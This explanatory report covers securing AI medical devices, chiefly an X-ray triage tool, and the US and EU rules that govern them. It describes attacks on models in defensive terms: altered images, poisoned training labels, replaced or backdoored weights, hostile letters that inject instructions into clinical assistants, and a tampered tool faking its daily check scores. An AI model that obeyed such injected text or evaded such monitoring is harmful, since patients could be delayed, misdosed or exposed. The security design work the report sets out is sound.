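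A hard dose limit is the closest medical equivalent. If a model outputs an infusion rate above a fixed maximum, the pump delivers the maximum instead. Many hospital pumps already have limits of this kind for particular drugs. The limit has to be on the pump or in separate software, not in the model's prompt.

One limit may not be enough. Suppose a patient needs 20 units of insulin a day and the pump allows up to 2 units an hour. A compromised model could give 48 units in a day without exceeding the hourly limit, so the pump also needs a daily limit. Neither limit would stop the model from giving no insulin. To detect that failure, the patient needs a separate glucose monitor with its own alarm.

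Patients also vary more than water tanks. Someone who has taken opioids for years may need a dose that would kill another patient, so a single maximum would be too low for the first or too high for the second. Hospitals can set limits by weight, age and previous prescriptions, but an attacker who falsifies the record can then change the limit. Hospitals also need a way for clinicians to exceed the limit in an emergency, and the model must not be able to use it.

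An attacker can trigger some interlocks on purpose. The ghost wall worked because stopping for an obstacle is normally the safe response. Similarly, a false glucose reading could make a pump withhold insulin from a patient who needs it. An interlock is safest where stopping does little harm or where a person can quickly take over.

Diagnosis is harder to protect this way, because equipment can't physically cap a result such as "no tumour". A hospital can still limit what happens after the result. It could require a biopsy before cancer surgery, which would catch many false tumours, including those an attacker has added to a scan. To guard against missed tumours, it could let the model move scans up the reading queue but never remove them or delay them beyond a fixed time. A radiologist would then still read every scan, but might agree with the model's mistake.

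## How engineers secure a system with a learned component

Take an invented product that can move scans up the reading queue but never remove them. It looks for urgent findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, and gives those X-rays priority. The hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day, and radiologists read them at a steady rate around the clock. Without the tool, each X-ray waits about 12 hours. (The figures for this hospital are invented too, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

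### Design

Engineers begin with a threat model, as they would for any hospital software. It covers ordinary threats such as stolen passwords, ransomware and files that crash the program. For the learned component, it also covers a technician who alters an image, a data supplier who mislabels training examples, and an intruder who replaces the file of weights.

The team then assumes that one of these attackers succeeds and works out what that attacker could do to patients. Least privilege limits the damage because the tool's account can read new chest X-rays and set a priority flag, but can't edit images or open other records.

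Engineers also have to limit what a learned component can do with its permitted actions, because a compromised model can do harm without breaking any access rule. For example, when a model flags a scan to move it up the queue, other scans move down. An attacker who controlled the model could flag every scan except one patient's, and radiologists would keep reading newer scans before that one.

The queue software therefore lets the tool promote at most 100 scans in any 24 hours. Radiologists read 100 scans in

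100 / 1,000 × 24 = 2.4 hours

so an attacker with complete control of the model can delay a scan to about 14.4 hours at most. This rule has to be in the queue software, where someone who breaks into the tool's server can't change it. It has a cost, because a major accident could produce more than 100 urgent scans in a day, and staff need a way to raise the limit by hand.

An attacker can also hide an urgent finding from the model. The scan then waits the normal 12 hours. This is the same outcome as without the tool only if the hospital keeps its older precautions, such as having radiographers phone a doctor when an image looks alarming.

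The tool's server has its own section of the network, where it can receive images from the PACS and send flags to the queue but can't connect to anything else. If the tool stops responding for five minutes, the queue returns to order of arrival and the screen shows that prioritization is off. The radiologist on duty at night should be able to switch the tool off without calling the manufacturer.

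### Where the list of attacks comes from

A team writing a threat model can start from published lists, because it will probably forget something if it works from memory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy that names and numbers each kind of attack. The March 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge (NIST, 2025). For example, altering an X-ray to hide a collapsed lung is "evasion", number NISTAML.022. The taxonomy also includes attacks that a radiology team might not think of, such as energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model slow or expensive to run.

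NIST released a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18. The draft focuses on AI agents and has a new index of attacks on them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). It will therefore be more useful for securing an assistant that can order drugs than for securing a classifier that sorts X-rays.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems and groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage. It helps a team trace a whole attack, for instance from a stolen password to the folder with the weights and then to a replaced model. ATLAS now also covers agents. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes a 2026 addition about stealing credentials for the tools an agent can use.

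The third list is specific to medicine. *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515, is a 26-page report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The report describes 15 types of threat, ties the assessment of each risk to patient safety, and suggests protections for each stage of development, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

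The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in February 2026, but there is no 2026 edition of CR515. AAMI (2026) says its committee chose a short report over a full standard because the threats were developing so quickly. In Arnett's article for 24×7 Magazine, quality consultant Eric Henry says CR515 doesn't make clear how its advice fits into manufacturers' existing development controls. He would use an established standard, IEC 81001-5-1, as the basis and add CR515 where it applies. An AAMI vice president told the magazine that there were no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard.

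A team that used only these AI-specific lists could overlook an outdated operating system. NIST leaves ordinary attacks on the computers that run AI to other taxonomies, and according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, CR515 covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently. AAMI intends CR515 to supplement SW96, its standard for managing security risks in medical devices. ISO also has guidance on applying ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning.

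Hospitals need security guidance for the whole organisation as well as for individual products. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to provide that organisation-wide guidance by adding AI to the agency's general cybersecurity framework. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reports that the December 2025 draft gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3.

### Build

Developers of ordinary software review each other's code, check outside libraries for known flaws and digitally sign the finished program. They also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's components. When someone discovers a flaw in an image-reading library, a hospital can search its SBOMs to find which products contain that library.

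The training data and weights need similar treatment because they determine the tool's behaviour as much as the code does. For each training image, the team records the hospital it came from, the account that labelled it and a hash of the file and label. The FDA recommends such hashes, according to Hogan Lovells. A hash can't detect a label that was already wrong when it arrived, so a radiologist still has to check a sample from each source.

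The team digitally signs the weights together with the alert threshold and the settings for resizing images. Otherwise, an attacker could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 and suppress most of the tool's alerts without touching the weights. The server checks the signature every time it loads the model. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, so the team uses a format that stores only numbers.

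An SBOM for this product should include models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM formats, have fields for both. The table shows a few entries.

| Component | What the entry records | When someone would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Library that reads DICOM files | Name, version, supplier | A researcher publishes a flaw in it |
| Foundation model | Supplier, version, hash | Another customer finds a backdoor |
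| 40,000 training X-rays from Hospital B | Dates, labelling accounts, hashes | Hospital B discovers a dishonest insider |
| 2,000 test X-rays | Source, hashes | The team suspects that some were also used for training |
| Alert threshold | Value, who approved it | An intruder has been on the server |

If Hospital B reports that one of its technicians falsified labels, the manufacturer can use this inventory to find every version of the tool that learned from that technician's images.

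The entry for the foundation model will probably be the weakest, because its supplier may not reveal what data it used. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the findings of a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI security incidents stress detailed records of models, data sources and dependencies on other companies. A hospital can most easily demand those records before it signs a contract.

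### Test

Ordinary security testing includes penetration tests and fuzz testing, in which a program sends thousands of malformed files to see whether any cause a crash. For the learned component, testers also carry out each attack in the threat model.

Engineers need to set a pass limit for each test. NIST's 2025 taxonomy doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. An attack success rate is a poor limit by itself, because it counts every wrong answer equally. An attack that removes priority from 90% of scans showing a slightly enlarged heart may do no harm, since those patients can wait 12 hours, but one that does the same to 10% of scans showing a collapsed lung could kill someone. The table therefore sets limits on delays to patients.

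| Attack | Test | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Compute gradient attacks on full-size files and send them along the hospital's normal route | Fewer than 5% of time-critical scans lose their priority |
| Replaced model | Install a model that gives the worst possible answers | No scan waits more than 14.4 hours |
| Overload | Send a day's scans in ten minutes | The queue returns to order of arrival within five minutes |
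| Malformed file | Fuzz testing | The tool may crash, but the PACS and the queue keep working |

Suppose the testers attack 60 time-critical scans and all 60 keep their priority. If the true success rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

so they can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. But this applies only to the attack they tried. NIST points out that there are no security proofs for the machine learning methods in wide use, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. A new attack could succeed far more often.

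The 14.4-hour limit is much more dependable because it follows from the rule in the queue software, so it holds for any model and any attack on the model. A team should put as much of its protection as possible into rules like this one.

### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can compute a gradient attack. Eniolade, whose study also tested membership inference, used AI agents for this work. Three language models each audited six small clinical models three times, for 54 runs in all. In each run, the agent received a clinical model, patient data and a written specification, and had to write its own code and produce a report within 40 commands.

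The audit measured resistance to the fast gradient sign method (F) and to membership inference (M). It also measured calibration (C), which is how well predicted probabilities match what happens to patients, and how far a patient's data had to move before the diagnosis changed (B). Each result is between 0 and 1, and the agent combined them into a score:

100 × (0.35F + 0.25M + 0.20C + 0.20B)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, meaning their results matched the reference answers within a set tolerance. The older GPT-4o completed 11. Five of its seven failures produced no report, and one produced an empty file. In the seventh, it measured all four parts correctly but added them up wrongly, reporting a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. A hospital could easily believe a wrong score like this, although it would notice a missing report.

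The weights in the formula come from an earlier paper by Eniolade, and no one else has validated them. With these weights, a model that failed the gradient test completely but did perfectly on everything else would score 65, just enough for a "conditional" verdict. In the study, the gradient attack reduced one breast cancer model's AUC by 0.996, almost the largest drop possible, but the model still scored 56.84. For the X-ray tool, a separate pass mark for each test would be safer than a single score, which can hide a serious weakness.

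The agents also had an easier job than a human auditor. The specification listed the attacks to run and gave the steps in pseudocode, so the study does not show that the agents would find a flaw nobody had described. This reflects the study's design rather than a known limit of the agents, since Claude Mythos Preview had already found many unknown flaws in ordinary software. The clinical models were also much simpler than an image network, with 30 or fewer measurements per patient. The audit did not cover poisoning.

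Even so, written audits are useful for work that a manufacturer has to repeat. An agent could rerun the same tests after every update for a few dollars, which would leave the specialists more time to look for new attacks.

### Operate

Testing before release can't find every attack, so the hospital has to keep checking the tool while it is in use. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

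Ordinary monitoring shows whether the server is running, who has logged in and which computers it contacts. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop thought such monitoring might miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour.

A hospital can check for changed behaviour simply by sending the same 50 stored X-rays through the tool every morning. The weights are fixed, so the scores should match those the hospital first recorded, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, someone has altered the weights or the settings, or a component has broken. This check should cause very few false alarms. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the hospital recorded the first scores. An intruder who recognised the 50 files could also make a tampered tool return the expected scores, so the hospital should replace some of the files regularly.

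For every scan, a log records the file's hash, the model's version, the score and the change in the queue. The tool can add entries to the log but can't delete them. If a doctor later reports a suspicious result, investigators can run the same file through the same version and should get the same score. A language model may give a different answer each time, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, so a hospital that uses one should save each answer and all the text the model received. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering changes to its logging guide to cover events in a model's lifecycle and the origin of its data.

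A drift alarm tracks totals, such as the number of scans the tool promotes. Suppose it normally promotes 50 of the 1,000 scans a day. Chance alone makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of about

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9

An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off if the daily total falls below about 29, which would quickly reveal a broken image feed. But an attacker who hides one urgent scan a day lowers the average only from 50 to 49. After n days the shortfall is n scans, while three standard deviations of the cumulative total are 3 × 6.9 × √n. The shortfall doesn't reach that threshold until about day 430, by which time the attacker has hidden about 430 urgent scans. In a real hospital it would take even longer, because weekends and flu seasons add to the variation.

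When a check fails, the hospital must be able to return to an earlier version within minutes. Ordinary software only needs the old program reinstalled, but the tool's old weights also need their own threshold and image settings, which is another reason to sign them together. Investigators should find out when the problem began before anyone relies on the old version, because it may contain the same backdoor. An attacker might also force a return to a version with a known weakness, so the manufacturer should publish a list of versions that the server must not load.

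This tool is easy to stop because it does only one thing. ExecutiveGov notes that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can act through its accounts on other systems. The hospital would also have to cancel those accounts' credentials.

### Why alarms are hard

Suppose the hospital adds a detector for tampered X-rays. It catches every tampered scan but also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. If someone tampers with one of the day's 1,000 scans, the staff get one real alarm and

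999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

false ones. An alarm therefore has only a 1 in 11 chance of being real, although the detector is right about 99% of all scans.

Real attacks are probably much rarer than one a day, and the problem gets worse as they become rarer:

| Tampered scans | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|
| One a day | 10 |
| One a week | 70 |
| One a year | 3,650 |

If staff take five minutes to check an alarm, they spend about 50 minutes a day on false ones. With one attack a year, they would spend around 300 hours on false alarms for each real one. They would probably stop checking carefully long before the attack.

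A better detector would help, but few could be good enough. With one attack a year, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 365,000 to raise only one false alarm for each real one. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need to test roughly 1.1 million clean scans without a false alarm.

The hospital could instead raise an alarm only when two different detectors both flag a scan. If each wrongly flags 1% of genuine scans and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from ten a day to one every ten days. But if each detector catches 90% of tampered scans, the pair catches only 81%. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because both detectors may wrongly flag a scan from an old machine or of a patient with a metal implant.

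A less laborious response to each alarm may work better than either of these. Radiologists have to read every X-ray anyway, so the queue software could show them the flagged ones early and without the tool's result. Ten early readings a day would add almost no work, and a radiologist who finds a collapsed lung that the tool missed can then ask for an investigation. This would not help against a forged scan that also fools the radiologist, and the hospital would do better to check the scanner's signature to catch those.

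### Repair

Suppose testers find that a faint pattern makes the tool miss collapsed lungs. The hospital can switch the tool off until a fix is ready, but readings for urgent patients will be slower.

After fixing ordinary software, programmers run regression tests to check that what worked before still works. These tests matter even more for the model, because retraining it on correctly labelled altered images also changes its answers to other scans. Suppose the old model missed 100 of 2,000 urgent test scans and the new one misses 80. The new model misses fewer scans overall, but it may catch 60 that the old one missed and miss 40 that the old one caught. If many of those 40 show collapsed lungs, the update could do more harm than good.

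Retraining can also bring back faults that the team has fixed. Training reduces the average loss over the examples it uses, so an earlier correction lasts only if the examples behind it are still in the data and numerous enough to matter. A developer who starts again from the supplier's foundation model and forgets to include the altered images used to fix a weakness last year will probably recreate that weakness. Someone who retrains from an old copy of the archive may restore poisoned images that a colleague had removed.

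The team therefore has to repeat nearly all its tests on the new model, including those of accuracy for each group of patients. It also has to choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.7 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.7 from the old one. If the training data include new patients, the team has to repeat the privacy tests too.

When a model's weights change, testers have to compute new attacks rather than rerun the old files. They designed each altered image to fool the old weights, so it may fail against the new model even if that model is just as vulnerable. The rule that limits promotions to 100 a day doesn't depend on the weights, so it needs no new test unless someone has changed the queue software.

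A hospital can't do most of this itself, but it can ask manufacturers about it. Henry recommends asking which threats they considered, what they assumed about incoming data, what their product writes to its logs, how they test and deliver updates, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update.

### Devices that can't receive patches

An AI tool may get its images from an X-ray machine that is much older than the tool. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in RunSafe's survey, 44% of health-care organisations said they used devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities, and 28% had devices that the manufacturer no longer supported. Kayof (2026) explains in *Secure Healthcare Networks with Zero Trust Device Segmentation* that most medical devices can't run security software, so hospitals have to protect them through the network. Kayof works for Akamai, which sells products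 for this purpose, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* also recommends isolating vulnerable devices.

Engineers can put a small, modern computer called a gateway between the X-ray machine and the rest of the network. The machine can send images only to the gateway and can receive only its list of patients. The gateway encrypts and signs each image before sending it to the image archive (PACS). An intruder elsewhere in the hospital can't reach the machine's old software directly, and malware on the machine can't easily spread.

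The gateway can't detect an image that malware altered before the machine sent it, or stop someone from plugging an infected USB stick into the machine. Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA now asks detailed security questions even about products whose only connection is a USB port.

Old devices are fairly easy to monitor. *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes medical devices as odd but predictable. If an X-ray machine has contacted the same two computers for years, a connection to a third is worth investigating and will rarely be a false alarm. X-ray images vary far more from patient to patient, so tampering with them is harder to detect.

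These protections must not keep staff from treating patients. Preuveneers says hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record at once in an emergency, with the checks done afterwards. The gateway could follow the same principle. If its signing software fails, it should still send X-rays to the radiologists, marked as unsigned, but withhold them from the tool. The patients would then wait their normal 12 hours.

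### Retirement

When the hospital stops using the tool, it closes the tool's accounts, erases patient data from the server and removes the server from the PACS's list of permitted computers. If someone forgets that last step, an intruder could later use the old server's name to request images.

Whether to delete the weights is a separate decision. They may reveal something about the patients in the training data, which is a reason to delete them. But a cancer diagnosis that the tool helped delay may come years later, and investigators would then need the exact model to find out whether someone had tampered with it. The manufacturer could keep one encrypted copy offline, with the inventory and the logs, and delete it after a fixed period.

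The tool's results may also outlast it. If the hospital stored the priority flags with the X-rays, a developer might later use the flags as labels to train a new model, which would learn the old model's mistakes and perhaps its backdoor. The hospital should therefore record which version of the tool produced each flag, so that developers can leave those flags out of the training data.

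## What the law and regulators require

A manufacturer's legal duty to do any of this depends first on whether its product counts as a medical device. A model that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs is a device in both the United States and the European Union, so regulators can keep it off the market. An assistant that summarises patient records may not be a device, even if anyone who can add a letter to a patient's record can attack it.

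### Which software the FDA regulates

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excludes software for running a hospital, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data.

The law also excludes some decision-support software from its definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, and those professionals must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so diagnostic imaging models remain devices even if professionals can review the basis for their results.

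The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency kept the basic distinction, but the Congressional Research Service describes the update as part of a somewhat deregulatory approach. Before the revision, the FDA treated a tool as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

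A tool that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, and shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion, is probably exempt from regulation as a medical device. The same tool would be a device if it advised the patient directly.

This exemption relies on the doctor's review, but that review often fails to stop a hostile system, and an attacker may have planted the guideline the doctor checks.

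Many clinicians also use general-purpose language models that no one has submitted to the FDA. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes a medical journal article that concluded these models probably meet the definition of a device but remain largely unregulated.

### What Section 524B demands

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding US law on the security of medical devices. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a manufacturer that applies to sell one must:

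- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- make patches available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials.

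FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that these duties apply to submissions made since March 29, 2023. An older device is exempt until its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review, so the law does little about the old scanners that many hospitals still use.

The law sets no deadline in days. It requires the manufacturer to offer patches but doesn't require the hospital to install them, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still have customers who take 491 days to patch.

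Section 524B fits ordinary software better than learned components. It doesn't mention training data or weights, and it doesn't define "vulnerability", so it is unclear whether a manufacturer has to fix a model that faint noise can fool. But "reasonable assurance" is a broad phrase, and the FDA can require whatever information it needs to judge whether a device meets the law's security requirements. The agency could therefore demand evidence about attacks on the model, although the law doesn't oblige it to.

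### Guidance and a draft

The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), recommends how manufacturers should design secure devices and document their work. It replaced a June 2025 version, mainly to match a new quality-management regulation, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the FDA's recommendations are non-binding and don't mandate specific technical measures. The recommendations include a threat model for the whole system and controls such as authentication, encryption and logging. A manufacturer can use other methods, but it must still show the FDA that the device meets Section 524B.

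The FDA's fullest list of attacks on models is in a separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) reports that the draft covers data poisoning, evasion, model theft, data leakage, model inversion (working out details of the training data from a model), and manipulation that biases a model or causes its performance to drift.

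That document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will be guidance, so it won't turn the list into compulsory tests.

### Approving model updates in advance

A patch that only closes a security hole in ordinary software usually needs no new FDA submission. But retraining a model also affects its other diagnoses, and a significant change normally requires another review.

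A manufacturer can avoid the second review with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

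Suppose a manufacturer needs 60 days to retrain the X-ray tool against a new attack and test the new model, and FDA review takes another 90. With a plan that covers this kind of retraining, hospitals could receive the model after 60 days instead of 150. But if they then take a year to install it, the total wait falls only from 515 days to 425, or by 17%.

A plan helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw. It might cover retraining on altered images but not adding a new detector. Plans also remove an outside check on each update, although FDA reviewers would probably not find a few hundred poisoned images among a million.

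Congress may speed up reviews further. A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would also specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which fall under the office that oversees health information technology.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

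Generative AI means models that produce new content, such as text or images. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper proposes no policy and leaves open whether carrying out its ideas would require new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

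It's debatable whether the FDA has authorised any generative device yet. The Congressional Research Service found none in June 2026, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol.

The FDA suggests ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Higher-ranked functions would need more evidence.

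The paper covers little about security. Innolitics lists ten proposed areas of testing. One includes prompt injection and other attempts to push a device beyond its intended use. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also do badly here. Another area, for agents, includes whether they stop for human approval before irreversible actions. None specifically covers poisoned training data or the extraction of patient records.

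The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this because a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one group of patients. Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to make similar exchanges in practice.

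Monitoring is a poor substitute for attack testing. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a device's answers and an attacker has corrupted 20 of them. The chance that the reviewers see even one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

and they would still have to recognise it as wrong.

### The dispute in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

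In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, supports using the two-part ranking to assess risk but opposes letting it automatically trigger a particular kind of review. The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks rather than of general "competency", and objective criteria for ranking each device.

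Testing a device on its intended tasks is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but attackers aren't limited to those tasks. A device that passes every test of medication advice may still follow instructions in a hostile letter to send out a patient's records. Manufacturers would need separate attack tests under either approach.

The hospitals' argument is convincing for the parts that only a developer can inspect, such as weights and training data, but less so for the hospital's own network, document collection and staff accounts. For example, a developer can't stop a hospital from giving an assistant permission to change every medication list.

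An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices after sale produced similar disagreements. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. The FDA may be unable to settle these disagreements by itself. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the agency's proposed approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

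### Delayed rules for hospitals

Section 524B applies to manufacturers, while the HIPAA Security Rule applies to hospitals and others that hold electronic patient records. In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter version of the rule after a large rise in major data breaches. It would require encryption, with some exceptions, and set deadlines for installing available patches. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch would have 15 days if the risk were critical.

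The proposal isn't law, so the existing rule still applies. Bourque (2026) reports that health-care providers criticized the proposal. The department now classes it as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date for a decision from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is only a planning estimate.

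### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written attacks on models into binding law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address:

- data poisoning, and tampering with pre-trained components;
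- adversarial examples and other inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

Manufacturers must take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a letter written to mislead an assistant is an input designed to make the model err. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument about which defences a product needs. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail.

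An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including diagnostic imaging software.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, kept them under the high-risk rules but moved the start date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date was delayed partly because the technical standards and assessment arrangements weren't ready.

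The amendment also narrowed the high-risk category. An AI feature that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as high-risk just because it is inside a medical device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Such a feature could still give an attacker a way into the device, so manufacturers should include it in their threat models.

Until August 2028, manufacturers still have to follow the EU's device regulations. These require information security and protection against unauthorised access, but they don't list attacks on models.

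### One law or two?

The industry association MedTech Europe wanted AI requirements for medical devices to be set by device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that the device regulations are already rigorous, and that a second set of obligations adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. The European Parliament supported this approach, but the EU's national governments insisted on keeping both laws.

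*Medical AI at Risk*, written by three academics for the advocacy group Health Action International in March 2026, argues against moving AI requirements into device law because patients' protection would then depend on later rules with no guaranteed date or content. Device law also focuses on manufacturers, while the AI Act requires hospitals to monitor systems and train staff.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks that the device regulations don't mention, so the industry's claim that the Act adds nothing on security is hard to accept. But legislators could copy those requirements into device law, which would give manufacturers one set of paperwork without weakening the protection. They would also have to copy the Act's duties on hospitals, since a manufacturer can't supervise who adds documents to a hospital's records.

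The academics wanted safeguards to apply immediately, which the final agreement didn't achieve either. The dispute continues. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent, and legislators are still revising the device regulations.

### Does anyone have to attack the model before sale?

In the United States, no binding rule specifically requires medical device makers to test their AI models against attacks. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act doesn't mention such tests, and the documents that discuss attacks on models are guidance, a draft and a discussion paper. FDA reviewers can still ask for these tests when they assess a particular device.

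The AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems before sale but doesn't explicitly require those tests to include attacks. However, a manufacturer would struggle to show that its model resists adversarial examples without trying some. The Act does explicitly require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. That testing is meant to find risks to society as a whole, so it may not reveal that a forged consensus note can change a newborn's treatment.

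### Who has to report an attack?

Neither system has a single duty to report every attack on a medical model. The table shows the main duties that could apply.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated |
| US device reporting | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries |
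| HIPAA | Hospitals and others that hold records | Improper access to or disclosure of patient data |
| EU device law | Manufacturers | Incidents that led or could have led to serious harm |
| EU AI Act, from 2028 | Manufacturers | For medical devices, only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Larger hospitals, among others | Incidents that cause serious disruption or damage |
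| GDPR | Hospitals and others that control personal data | Access to, loss of or changes to personal data, if people are at risk |

Suppose an attacker's referral letter makes an AI assistant recommend a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist notices in time. In the United States, the device rules don't require the hospital to report the event, because nobody was hurt. The manufacturer might have to report it, but only if the assistant is legally a device and the manufacturer learns what happened. In the EU, the manufacturer might have to report an incident that could have caused serious harm, but there too it depends on the hospital to tell it what happened.

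Other hospitals could then receive the same letter without warning. A 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents to the government, but the detailed rules were still in progress in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. A single hostile letter would probably be too small an incident to require a report.

### When a hospital builds on a general-purpose model

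Suppose a hospital connects a general-purpose model to its patient records and uses it to recommend treatment. According to Covington, the FDA's discussion paper makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, because testing the foundation model alone isn't enough. A hospital that builds its own device may therefore have to evaluate it as a manufacturer would. If the tool qualifies as exempt decision support, however, Section 524B doesn't apply.

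The hospital may know little about the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about training data and design makes it hard to trace an error to its source. The supplier may also change the model without involving the hospital. Innolitics recommends a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice of changes.

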